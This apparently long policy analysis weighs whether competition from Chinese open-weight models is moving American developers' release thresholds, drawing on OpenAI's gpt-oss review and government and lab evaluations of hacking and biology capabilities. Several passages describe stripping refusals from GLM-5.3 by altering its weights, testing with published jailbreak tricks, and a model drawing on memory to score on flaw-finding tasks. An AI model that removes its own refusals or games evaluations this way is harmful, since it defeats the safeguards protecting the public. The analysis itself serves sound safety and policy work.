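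OpenAI did not adopt three of the urgent recommendations:

- *Let the model make several attempts and keep the best one, in every test.* OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from repeating the rest.
- *Measure how well an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give.* OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions it used, so the result would reveal little about real malicious tasks.
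- *Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly.* OpenAI kept it, saying that it gave a unique safety signal and that broader changes to the criteria were outside the scope of this release.

OpenAI's decision to keep ProtocolQA matters most for the threshold. Every model failed that test, so if a model has to do well on it to count as High, keeping it makes High harder to reach and a model easier to release. OpenAI presented the decision as the cautious choice, and laboratory skill is important to test. Keeping ProtocolQA probably had little effect on this release, because the models also fell short on TroubleshootingBench.

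The reply about closed models is also only partly convincing. An attacker could use a strong closed model for the harmless-looking parts of a project and turn to gpt-oss only for the parts the closed model refuses. Harmless stand-in questions can't measure that, as OpenAI said, but that is a reason to devise better questions.

METR's most serious complaint was about the threshold for calling a model High. It asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it used a "holistic process," and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them, explain the reasoning behind them or say how it had registered them. OpenAI's model card lists this recommendation as implemented, while METR considers it only partly addressed.

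OpenAI accepted only recommendations from METR that it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR to judge whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before METR published its account. METR says its conclusions did not change, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to how the discussion of thresholds differed between an early draft and the published paper.

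### Whether the comparison moved the threshold

Wallace and colleagues write that they gave differential harm, their term for marginal risk, "higher weight than previous OpenAI releases." So by August 2025 the Chinese models were part of OpenAI's safety assessment as well as its commercial reasoning. The researchers attribute the higher weight to how little a developer can do once it has published the weights, not to competition.

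In the model card, OpenAI describes the comparison as an additional test. After finding that gpt-oss was below High, the company asked whether releasing it might still advance the frontier of dangerous biology. The comparison could therefore have stopped the release, but it could not have justified releasing a model that reached High.

| | Adds little to existing open models | Adds a lot to existing open models |
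|---|---|---|
| Below High | gpt-oss, which OpenAI published | Would test whether the comparison can stop a release |
| High | Would test whether the comparison can excuse a release | Would test whether OpenAI ever publishes against both results |

gpt-oss is in the one box that reveals nothing about which test has priority. It passed both, so OpenAI never had to choose between them. Someone who thinks competition has already raised OpenAI's threshold can't rely on this case, and neither can someone who thinks the threshold will hold.

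Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI share the worry that small steps add up, and want developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They also expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and said that releasing them safely would then probably require new methods, such as ways to stop users retraining a model for harm. This hints that they did not mean to excuse a High model by pointing to a Chinese one, since they would then have had less need of such methods.

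The researchers, however, don't decide what OpenAI publishes, and the company's framework allows it to adjust safeguards after a rival's release. The emphasis of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* also shifted slightly between versions. The original abstract says that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. The version for the ICLR machine-learning conference says instead that the results led the researchers to believe the "net new harm" was limited. The new wording describes marginal risk, but one reworded sentence is weak evidence of a change in policy.

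OpenAI probably wouldn't have published the same model two years earlier, because it had released no open-weight language model since GPT-2. But that is weak evidence that its limit on danger was lower then. Altman described the lack of open releases as a strategic mistake, and a company that keeps all its new language models closed will withhold even a harmless one. OpenAI clearly became willing in 2025 to publish such weights at all. To find out whether its limit on danger has moved since then, outsiders would need to compare the criteria it applied to gpt-oss with those it applies to a later open model, and OpenAI has not published the 2025 criteria for biology.

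## What American developers have released since gpt-oss

gpt-oss was below OpenAI's High level when the company published it, and it added little to what Chinese open models could already do, so OpenAI never had to decide which of these two tests took priority. American open models have become much stronger since then, and a later release could have forced that decision. Meta, Amazon and Thinking Machines published weights in the second half of 2026. None of these releases has been shown to cross a limit its developer had earlier set for open weights, but there is little public evidence about their dangers.

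### The releases and their safety evidence

In the table, "missing" marks a point that remains unestablished. It does not mean that the developer ran or published no tests.

| Release | Against leading Chinese open models | Dangerous-capability tests | Limit cited | Rivals' models used to justify release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' Inkling, July 2026 | Missing | Assessed for added risk | No material risk beyond existing open models | Yes, though the company calls this "not sufficient" |
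| Google's Gemma 4 31B, out by August 2026 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Meta's Muse Glimmer, 10 August 2026 | Strong for its size, but about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3 | Evaluated; results missing | Meta's own framework | Missing |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open, 15 October 2026 | Behind Kimi K3 in programming, ahead in one test of tool use | Results in the model card; full report promised | Meta's own framework | Not in the announcement |
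| Reflection AI's Beam, announced October 2026 | Behind | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Amazon's Ergo, 1 December 2026 | Ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's own programming test | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Nvidia's Nemotron, expansion planned in December 2026 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| An OpenAI successor to gpt-oss | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

For most of this period, American open models were far behind Chinese ones. In almost every month of 2026, the largest Chinese open release had more parameters than the largest American one, according to the Manhattan Institute. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* in mid-October that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western ones. He thought that week's American releases had cut the gap roughly in half, although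 Reflection had not yet published Beam's weights.

An American developer that trails the Chinese leader can still release a dangerous model, but it is less likely to be the first to release one that dangerous. Releases before October 2026 were therefore unlikely to show what American developers do when staying competitive requires being the first to release a model at a new level of danger.

A successor to gpt-oss would be especially informative because outsiders could compare OpenAI's reasoning about the two releases. Lambert called Meta's model the strongest American open model "by quite some margin," so any successor OpenAI had published by mid-October was well behind it.

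### Meta closes its best model and opens an older one

Meta is the most useful company to study because it released the weights of some models and withheld others while Chinese competition was growing. It launched the open-weight Llama family in February 2023. In July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025).

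In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. Fortune (2026) called the model even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, because outside developers could use it only through a private preview. According to the Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta turned to closed models after it fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

Four months later, on 10 August, Meta partly returned to releasing weights when it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. Meta compared it with two models of about the same size, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, according to Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model*. The same day, Zuckerberg promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which he called Meta's latest foundation model.

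Meta kept the promise in October, when the model was no longer its latest. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September and declined to say whether it would open that model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It had also launched the more advanced Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI unit, said the company kept its most advanced technology private for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta's approach resembles Glenn's proposal that developers publish a model's weights once they have a newer one.

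This sequence comes closer than anything else in the record to a developer publishing what it had once held back. But Meta may have kept the April model's weights private for reasons other than danger. It also published a later version, so it did not simply change its mind about the same weights.

Meta's safety assessment from April also doesn't reveal what the company thought about an open release. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that filtering the training data, subsequent safety training, and guardrails in the surrounding system helped the model refuse requests about biological and chemical weapons. It judged the model within safe margins "given its deployment context," which at the time meant Meta's own website and app, plus a private preview for selected users. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the surrounding guardrails, so the model could have been unsafe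 to publish even if it was safe for Meta to host.

Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the open version additional safety training because of the particular risks of open weights. It reports strong safeguards across the risks it measured and says the model met its framework's thresholds for release. An attacker could try to undo the extra training, and the announcement does not mention a test like the one OpenAI ran on a deliberately retrained gpt-oss.

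Meta put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon," so people could download the weights before the report was available.

Muse Spark Open could also help an attacker who wants to work in private, without renting servers from a company that might notice, because it can run on equipment too small for Kimi K3. On test scores alone, an attacker would gain little by using it instead of K3. It scored 76.4 on one programming test and K3 scored 85, according to Meta's figures, which Arab48 (2026) took from the technology site SiliconANGLE. But Meta optimised its model to run on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. At one byte per parameter, the model's 816 billion parameters take up 816 gigabytes, which fits in that memory. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would need 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each.

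### Amazon's Ergo and the missing hacking results

Amazon's first open-weight model, Ergo, may outperform some of the strongest Chinese models. It has 1.1 trillion parameters and scored 65.4 on the company's internal test of software engineering, above Kimi K3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but below GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Amazon ran the tests itself and chose the comparison models, so the ranking needs outside confirmation.

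If the ranking is right, Ergo's hacking ability matters a great deal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, a slightly later model than GPT-5.5, High for cybersecurity. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from K3.1 Pro's training, which seems to have lowered its hacking score. Unless Amazon took a similar precaution, Ergo could be about as good as K3.1 Pro at software engineering and better at hacking. Ergo could also be above or below OpenAI's High level, and a software engineering score doesn't measure either. A hacking test of a retrained version would be much better evidence.

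Amazon has carried out such assessments before. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) at Amazon published danger tests for Nova 2.0 Lite, a closed model, covering three kinds of risk, including offensive hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had earlier reported on its Premier model. If Amazon published equally detailed results for Ergo, outsiders can compare the models. Otherwise, the public has less evidence about Ergo than about Nova 2.0 Lite, even though Nova 2.0 Lite is the one Amazon can still withdraw.

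In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, Amazon also promises to apply "appropriate safeguards" once tests show that a model has crossed a critical capability threshold. For a model like Ergo, those safeguards would have to still work on the user's own computer. Ergo's licence requires users to follow an acceptable use policy, which is not a safeguard of that kind.

### Whether any threshold has risen

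The clearest change since gpt-oss is that the models have become more capable. Sixteen months after OpenAI released a model close to o4-mini, Amazon released one that beat GPT-5.5 on at least one test. The danger threshold for release may still be the same, as long as every model stayed below it.

A change in release threshold would be easiest to find at Meta, which assessed the April version of Muse Spark under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and the open version under its later Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The two frameworks may still set the same limits. Meta based the earlier framework's thresholds on catastrophic outcomes from hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. To show that Meta had raised its release threshold, a critic would need to find that the later framework permits an outcome the earlier one ruled out, or requires less evidence that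 an open model can't cause such an outcome.

Thinking Machines comes closest to basing its release limit on what rivals have published. But there is no evidence that it used its comparison with existing open models to justify releasing a model that had failed a fixed test.

Such comparisons can mean very little for an American model built from a Chinese one. The Manhattan Institute reports that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 were built from Chinese models. Suppose a Chinese model can already guide a novice through eight of the ten steps needed to make a weapon, and an American company retrains it to write better legal documents. The company can truthfully say that the retraining added no danger, although the model it publishes is still very dangerous. Publishing it also gives attackers another copy, which they could keep using if the Chinese developer withdrew the original.

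It is harder to rule out that developers are testing less thoroughly. OpenAI had outsiders review its testing method for gpt-oss and described the recommendations it rejected. Meta says its recent open models met its own standards, and it may have tested them just as thoroughly. So far outsiders can mainly see higher general scores, not whether the tests were equally strict.

If Meta's threshold has moved at all, there is also reason to think it has moved down. The company used to publish the weights of its most advanced models and now keeps them closed. If it had developed Muse Wonder in 2024, it might well have published it. Meta may have become more cautious for commercial reasons, in response to more dangerous models, or both, but its choice of which models to publish doesn't fit the simple view that Chinese competition makes American developers less careful every year.

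### How competition can keep weights closed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, like Meta, generally keep their most advanced models closed, according to Fortune (2026). They compete with the same Chinese companies as Meta and Amazon, so Chinese competition alone cannot explain why some American developers publish large models and others don't. What each company sells probably explains more of the difference.

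Competition can also be a reason to publish less. The Manhattan Institute says leading American developers keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. Meta's work on Muse Glimmer shows how useful direct access to a model can be for distillation. Meta trained Glimmer mainly by logit distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible next piece of text. These probabilities contain more information than the finished answer. A company that sells access to a closed model can withhold them, but anyone who runs downloaded weights can calculate them.

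Rivals can still distill a model whose weights are closed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's closed Fable model to build Kimi K3. The Manhattan Institute says Chinese developers have used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Anthropic can look for such accounts and ban them. But if it published Fable's weights, a rival could collect as many answers as its own computers could produce, and Anthropic couldn't stop it by banning accounts.

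A stronger Chinese industry can win customers who want open weights, which gives American developers a reason to publish theirs. But it can also make better use of whatever Americans publish, which is a reason to withhold weights. This second effect is probably strongest for frontier models, which are also the most likely to be dangerous.

### Why the record cannot settle the cause

Showing that Chinese competition caused these releases would require knowing what American companies would have done without it. Every American developer has faced that competition since DeepSeek published R1, so there is no unaffected company for comparison. Earlier releases don't help much either, because Meta published Llama when Chinese open models were a smaller concern and so clearly had other reasons for openness.

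Zuckerberg used Chinese competition to argue for open models. Around the release of Muse Glimmer, he called for removing hurdles that make it harder for American open models to compete. The Indian Express quotes him objecting to one such hurdle, restrictions on training data. He also said that restricting access to foreign open models wasn't an effective solution. This is evidence that competition influenced Meta's lobbying and perhaps its decision to publish, but not that Meta accepted more danger.

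The timing of Meta's promise fits more than one explanation. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July, and on 10 August Zuckerberg promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta could hardly have trained a large new model in those 25 days, but it could have responded to Kimi K3 by deciding to publish one it already had. However, The Indian Express reported in August that Meta was preparing a more powerful model, known internally as Watermelon. A company about to release a better model loses less by giving away its current one, whether or not a Chinese rival has just released a model.

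Amazon's explanation is just as hard to interpret. Ron Diamant, a vice president in its chips division, said that no American company with Amazon's reputation offered an open-weight model, and that Amazon had decided to "plug that hole," according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). Meta, however, had published Muse Spark Open less than seven weeks earlier. If Chinese open models had never existed, companies would have had fewer open models to choose from, and Amazon might have had even more reason to release one. But Chinese developers may have created much of the demand by showing companies that an open model could be good enough for difficult work.

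Amazon can profit from Ergo without charging for the weights. It sells access to the model through its Bedrock cloud service for $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, and runs it there on its own Trainium3 chips. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, used the launch to say that people were "sleeping on" the company's chip business. Nvidia, which plans to expand its Nemotron family, has a similar interest in chip sales. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint, says in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) that open models can bring work to a company's cloud and hardware, but she considers lasting revenue from them uncertain.

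Customers also care about cost. On OpenRouter, the number of paid tokens grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, while spending grew 7.6-fold, so the average price per token fell by 83%. These figures don't separate open models from closed ones, but a market where people buy far more output at much lower prices would favour cheap models wherever they came from.

The pressure from China also appears to vary widely by market. In the latest week that UA.News cites, Chinese developers accounted for 73% of the tokens on OpenRouter and American ones for 19%. But American models had 81% of the app download market in the third quarter of 2026, according to an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. A company that sells cloud services to programmers may therefore feel far more pressure from Chinese models than one that depends on a popular chat app.

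The record also omits open releases that developers cancelled without announcing them. Suppose a company prepares five models for open release, finds that two are too dangerous and quietly cancels them. Outsiders see three releases and no refusals, and may conclude that the company publishes everything. A company that published three models despite its own test results would look the same. Outsiders could tell the two companies apart only if developers reported which open releases they cancelled and why.

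The export controls that China's Ministry of Commerce proposed in October 2026 may provide a better test if China adopts them. If strong Chinese weights stopped being available and American developers then began withholding models with dangerous abilities they had previously been willing to publish, that would be good evidence that competition had raised their thresholds. If they kept publishing such models, the result would be harder to interpret, because customers who had lost their Chinese supplier would be looking for an American one.

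## How close Chinese open models are to the danger thresholds

In hacking, the best Chinese open-weight model is probably past the point at which OpenAI began treating its own models as High, but well short of the model OpenAI rated Critical. In biology there is too little public evidence to say. Much of what outsiders know comes from CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI.

### Four to seven months behind in hacking

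In July 2026, UK AISI compared two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed American ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each Chinese model to the closed model it most resembled and gives the number of months between their releases.

The first comparison used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Someone with a technical background and little security experience could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 required at least ten years of experience in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro performed similarly to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

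The second comparison used simulated computer networks. In one, The Last Ones, a model must complete a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models of its time. The 4-to-7-month range therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, whose lag on this network was longer.

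AISI gives the test networks less weight because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stops halfway lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. But OpenAI's High level is partly about automating whole operations, and an attack on a network is closer to that than a short puzzle is. Seven months may therefore be the better figure for High, although these networks are easier to attack than real ones because they have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

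AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, so its comparison leaves out price. A full run on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help with a step the model sometimes gets right, though not with one it can never do. An attacker on a budget may therefore be closer to the frontier than the lag suggests.

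AISI had estimated the lag at 6 to 10 months in internal tests through most of 2025, so the lag has since shrunk. AISI warns that its tests covered only hacking and that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn." It also declined to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April.

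### CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2

CAISI got nearly the same answer by a different method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines many tests into one score by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. This would raise a 50% chance to about 91%.

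By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. Its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2, in December 2025. General benchmarks would therefore have made GLM-5.2 look further from the danger level than it was.

The pattern was different in 2025, when CAISI tested three DeepSeek models. The largest gaps were in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved 20% to 80% more tasks, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. The two countries' models were about level on science questions. CAISI used different tests and models that year, so the comparison is rough, but Chinese developers seem to have caught up quickly in one of the areas the danger thresholds cover.

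Public tests can also make a model look closer to the frontier than it is. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and on a well-known public test GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by only 14 points. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7, against 60.7 for Opus 4.8 and 80.1 for Mythos Preview, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6.

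### What a model can do and what it refuses to do

CAISI measured ability and refusals separately because a model may refuse a request it could fulfil, or agree to one and give a useless answer. For the ability tests, it used versions of the American models without the outer filters that normally apply to customers.

Whether GLM-5.2 refused a request depended on how openly malicious it was. The model refused most of 30 plainly criminal requests, even when testers used published tricks for getting around refusals. It never refused during ten longer tasks with no stated criminal purpose that involved building a working attack on a software flaw. Testing it only on the 30 requests would have made it seem much safer than it was.

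Refusals are also weak evidence of safety when a model's weights are public. Anthropic's researchers altered the weights of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, to suppress its refusals, a technique called abliteration. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the released model had refused about as often as Anthropic's own, while the altered one refused only 6% of the time. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the altered model could still do most of its normal work. How close an open model is to the High or Critical threshold therefore depends on what it can do.

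### Adding the lag to OpenAI's dates

OpenAI first treated a launched model as High for cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated Astra Critical on 1 September. If open models trail by four to seven months, they would reach similar levels on the dates below, which are illustrative and not a forecast.

| Level | OpenAI's date | Four months later | Seven months later |
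|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 February 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Critical | 1 September 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |

The June date is partly circular. AISI got its four-month figure by matching GLM-5.2 with models that included GPT-5.3-Codex itself, so the table repeats that measurement rather than making a prediction. The measurement is still important because it means anyone could download a model about as good on short tasks as the first one OpenAI treated as High.

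That doesn't prove GLM-5.2 was High, because OpenAI had applied the label to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution. If the first model to truly reach High came out in April 2026 instead, the dates for an open model would run from August to November.

The lag also changes. If it is the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured in 2025, an open model would match Astra between March and July 2027. Any forecast based on a fixed lag also assumes that Chinese developers want the ability and will release open models that have it, which became less certain in the autumn of 2026.

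### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Two Chinese releases since then give a better check. The first was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the two governments tested together that July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

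K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone gives it access to the network and tells it to attack. That falls short of OpenAI's High level, which refers to reasonably well-defended targets.

The governments also ran ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks and gives credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, which the best American models reached in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

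Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did get that far. The company presented it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The main results come from Anthropic, Z.ai and the security company Irregular:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed American model | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on Chrome flaws in 410 attempts | 50 | 56 (Mythos Preview) | Anthropic |
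| Taking full control of a program's execution, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) | Anthropic |
| ExploitBench, counting partial progress | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) | Z.ai |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) | Z.ai |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra), in a different set | Irregular |

GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, but trailed newer American models. That suggests a lag of four or five months, even for the jump AISI had been unwilling to extrapolate from. CAISI also estimated a lag of about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

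Anthropic sells closed models and gains if people fear open ones. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) presents its findings as evidence that Mythos-like models have now reached the public. Other results make the paper's figures easier to believe. Kimi K3 scored zero in Anthropic's tests, matching its 0 of 41 in the governments' tests. Z.ai's own figure of 54.4% on ExploitBench, reported by Baptista and Chen, is close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, though nobody had verified Z.ai's figure, and Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently.

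Whole attacks still look harder for open models than single exploits. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular first saw this kind of progress through multi-stage attacks in GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3. AISI's tests also showed open models lagging further behind on networks than on short tasks.

In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. This is another reason for caution, because a model that remembers the original can spot a change without understanding the code, and that skill is much less useful on code it has not seen. Closed models also draw on memory this way, so it may distort scores for both kinds of model.

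But memory can't be the whole explanation. In a session with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40 (both examples are from Kumari). People took part in these sessions, but automating such work is one way to reach OpenAI's High level. GLM-5.3 is probably at or near that level.

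If so, an American developer can't match GLM-5.3 at hacking without losing some of its margin below High. It could still match GLM-5.3 at ordinary work, if customers don't mind a model that is worse at hacking. Critical is further away, because a model at that level can hack even well-defended systems without human help.

### Biology, where the evidence is thin

The best public comparison of Chinese open models in biology is still the one OpenAI made for gpt-oss in 2025. The Chinese models in it, which OpenAI tested without retraining, are now several generations old.

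In the newest government test, CAISI put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models did, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI notes that the test covers "compliance and detail, not accuracy," so a detailed recipe that would never work counts the same as one that would. The result shows that GLM-5.2 is more compliant than American models but gives little evidence of whether its answers are any good.

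General science tests suggest that Chinese models have a lot of scientific knowledge. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%, a difference within the margin of error. But these questions don't test the ability to find mistakes in laboratory work, and weakness in that skill kept gpt-oss below the High threshold.

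The best models have since improved at this kind of work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now outperform experts with doctorates at laboratory troubleshooting. The report covers AI models in general, so some Chinese open models may still be weak at troubleshooting, but it would be unsafe to assume so.

The lag in hacking is not a reliable estimate of the lag in biology. ChatGPT Agent was rated High for biology in July 2025. Adding the hacking lag of four to seven months would put an equally capable open model between November 2025 and February 2026, but AISI's warning applies directly to that calculation. The lag in biology could be longer, because a laboratory experiment may take weeks, while programmers can check instantly whether an attack works, which makes hacking easy to practise in training. It could also be shorter, because Chinese models already matched American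 ones on science questions in 2025.

So much time has passed that a Chinese open model may well have reached High in biology. An American developer that wanted to cite such a model to justify a release would have to run the missing tests itself, on a Chinese model retrained as thoroughly as its own.

### Whether distillation and chips will hold the baseline back

Between June and August 2026, K3 replaced GLM-5.2 as the strongest open model for hacking, and GLM-5.3 then replaced K3. How long that pace lasts depends partly on where the improvements come from.

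Distillation is one possible source, but neither Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot nor the reports of fraudulent accounts show how much K3 gained from it. Blocking the copied answers would barely change the lag if they saved Moonshot a few weeks, but it could stall the next model if they supplied most of K3's skill. The clearest test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the developer could do.

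The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weak at building cyberattacks. That would make sense if filters on American models block most answers about hacking, because a model trained on the remaining answers would learn to program well but remain poor at hacking.

GLM-5.3, however, probably got much of its hacking ability from Z.ai's own training. It nearly matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to a small group of organisations, so Z.ai would have had little chance to copy that model's answers, though it could have learned from American models on general sale. Action against distillation might therefore slow Chinese models in general without doing much to limit their hacking ability, which worries people most.

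Chips limit Chinese developers in a different way, because companies need them both to train models and to serve customers. American export controls on chips haven't stopped the lag in hacking ability from shrinking, though it might have shrunk faster without them.

Chinese companies also don't seem to expect a shortage of chips to stop them. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but its market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, which makes it easier for the company to raise money for computing.

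### Whether Chinese developers will keep publishing

More capable Chinese models raise the baseline only if somebody publishes their weights. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, but the model could still build complete attacks when the company published its weights. Tencent and Moonshot took a stronger precaution by weakening their models' hacking ability. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing hacking material from training balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect."

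The Chinese government may want more than voluntary restraint. Its draft export controls of 16 October 2026 would cover 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. They would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code and require licences for AI that helps find software flaws, according to the Hong Kong financial site etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026).

Other parts of the draft would restrict exports of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, also reports a threshold for the computing used in training. The Straits Times describes the limits as applying to models trained on data that China considers important. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report carried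 by Boston 25 News, mentions no such condition for large models. This condition could determine whether the rule covers a model like Kimi K3.

Size is also a poor guide to danger. K3 is well over the 2-trillion line but built no complete attacks in the governments' Chrome tests, while the small GLM-5.3-Flash built one for about $20. The ranking rule would be more likely to cover a strong hacking model, and the ban on malicious-code technology might cover one directly if officials decided that model weights count as that technology.

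For most open releases, though, the draft seems fairly permissive. The commerce ministry says it wants to encourage open source and would license such exports automatically, so a company could in practice publish as soon as it had filed the paperwork. Automatic licensing presumably wouldn't apply to technology on the banned list. The licensing process would also let Beijing see what companies were about to publish, and give officials a procedure they could tighten later.

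Beijing has already started collecting that information. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the government required companies to register exports of all 40 technologies immediately, before the final list takes effect, which it had never done with an earlier draft. ChinaTalk interprets this as a way to gather data before deciding what to license. It also notes that officials still have to decide what counts as exporting a model, since models aren't physically shipped.

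The most likely change is therefore that new Chinese open models keep improving at ordinary work but improve more slowly at hacking. That would make it easier for an American developer to compete without publishing a dangerous model. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, and people who have downloaded GLM-5.3 will keep it whatever Beijing decides. An American company that judges its releases by what attackers can already get could still cite GLM-5.3 years from now, even if no Chinese developer ever publishes another model as good at hacking.

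## Whether dangerous capabilities can be kept out of released weights

An American developer would not need to cite GLM-5.3 if it could publish a model that did ordinary work just as well but was much worse at hacking, because it could keep its users without raising its release threshold. Researchers have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data, training models so that later changes to their weights have less effect, and gathering dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer removes before release.

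In the invented example, usefulness and danger rise together, and the best Chinese open model gains 4 points a month. If an American developer learned to make its models 20 points less dangerous at the same usefulness, it could match its rival for five more months (20 ÷ 4). The condition *A* + *b* ≤ *T* − *m* would then hold for 11.75 months instead of 6.75.

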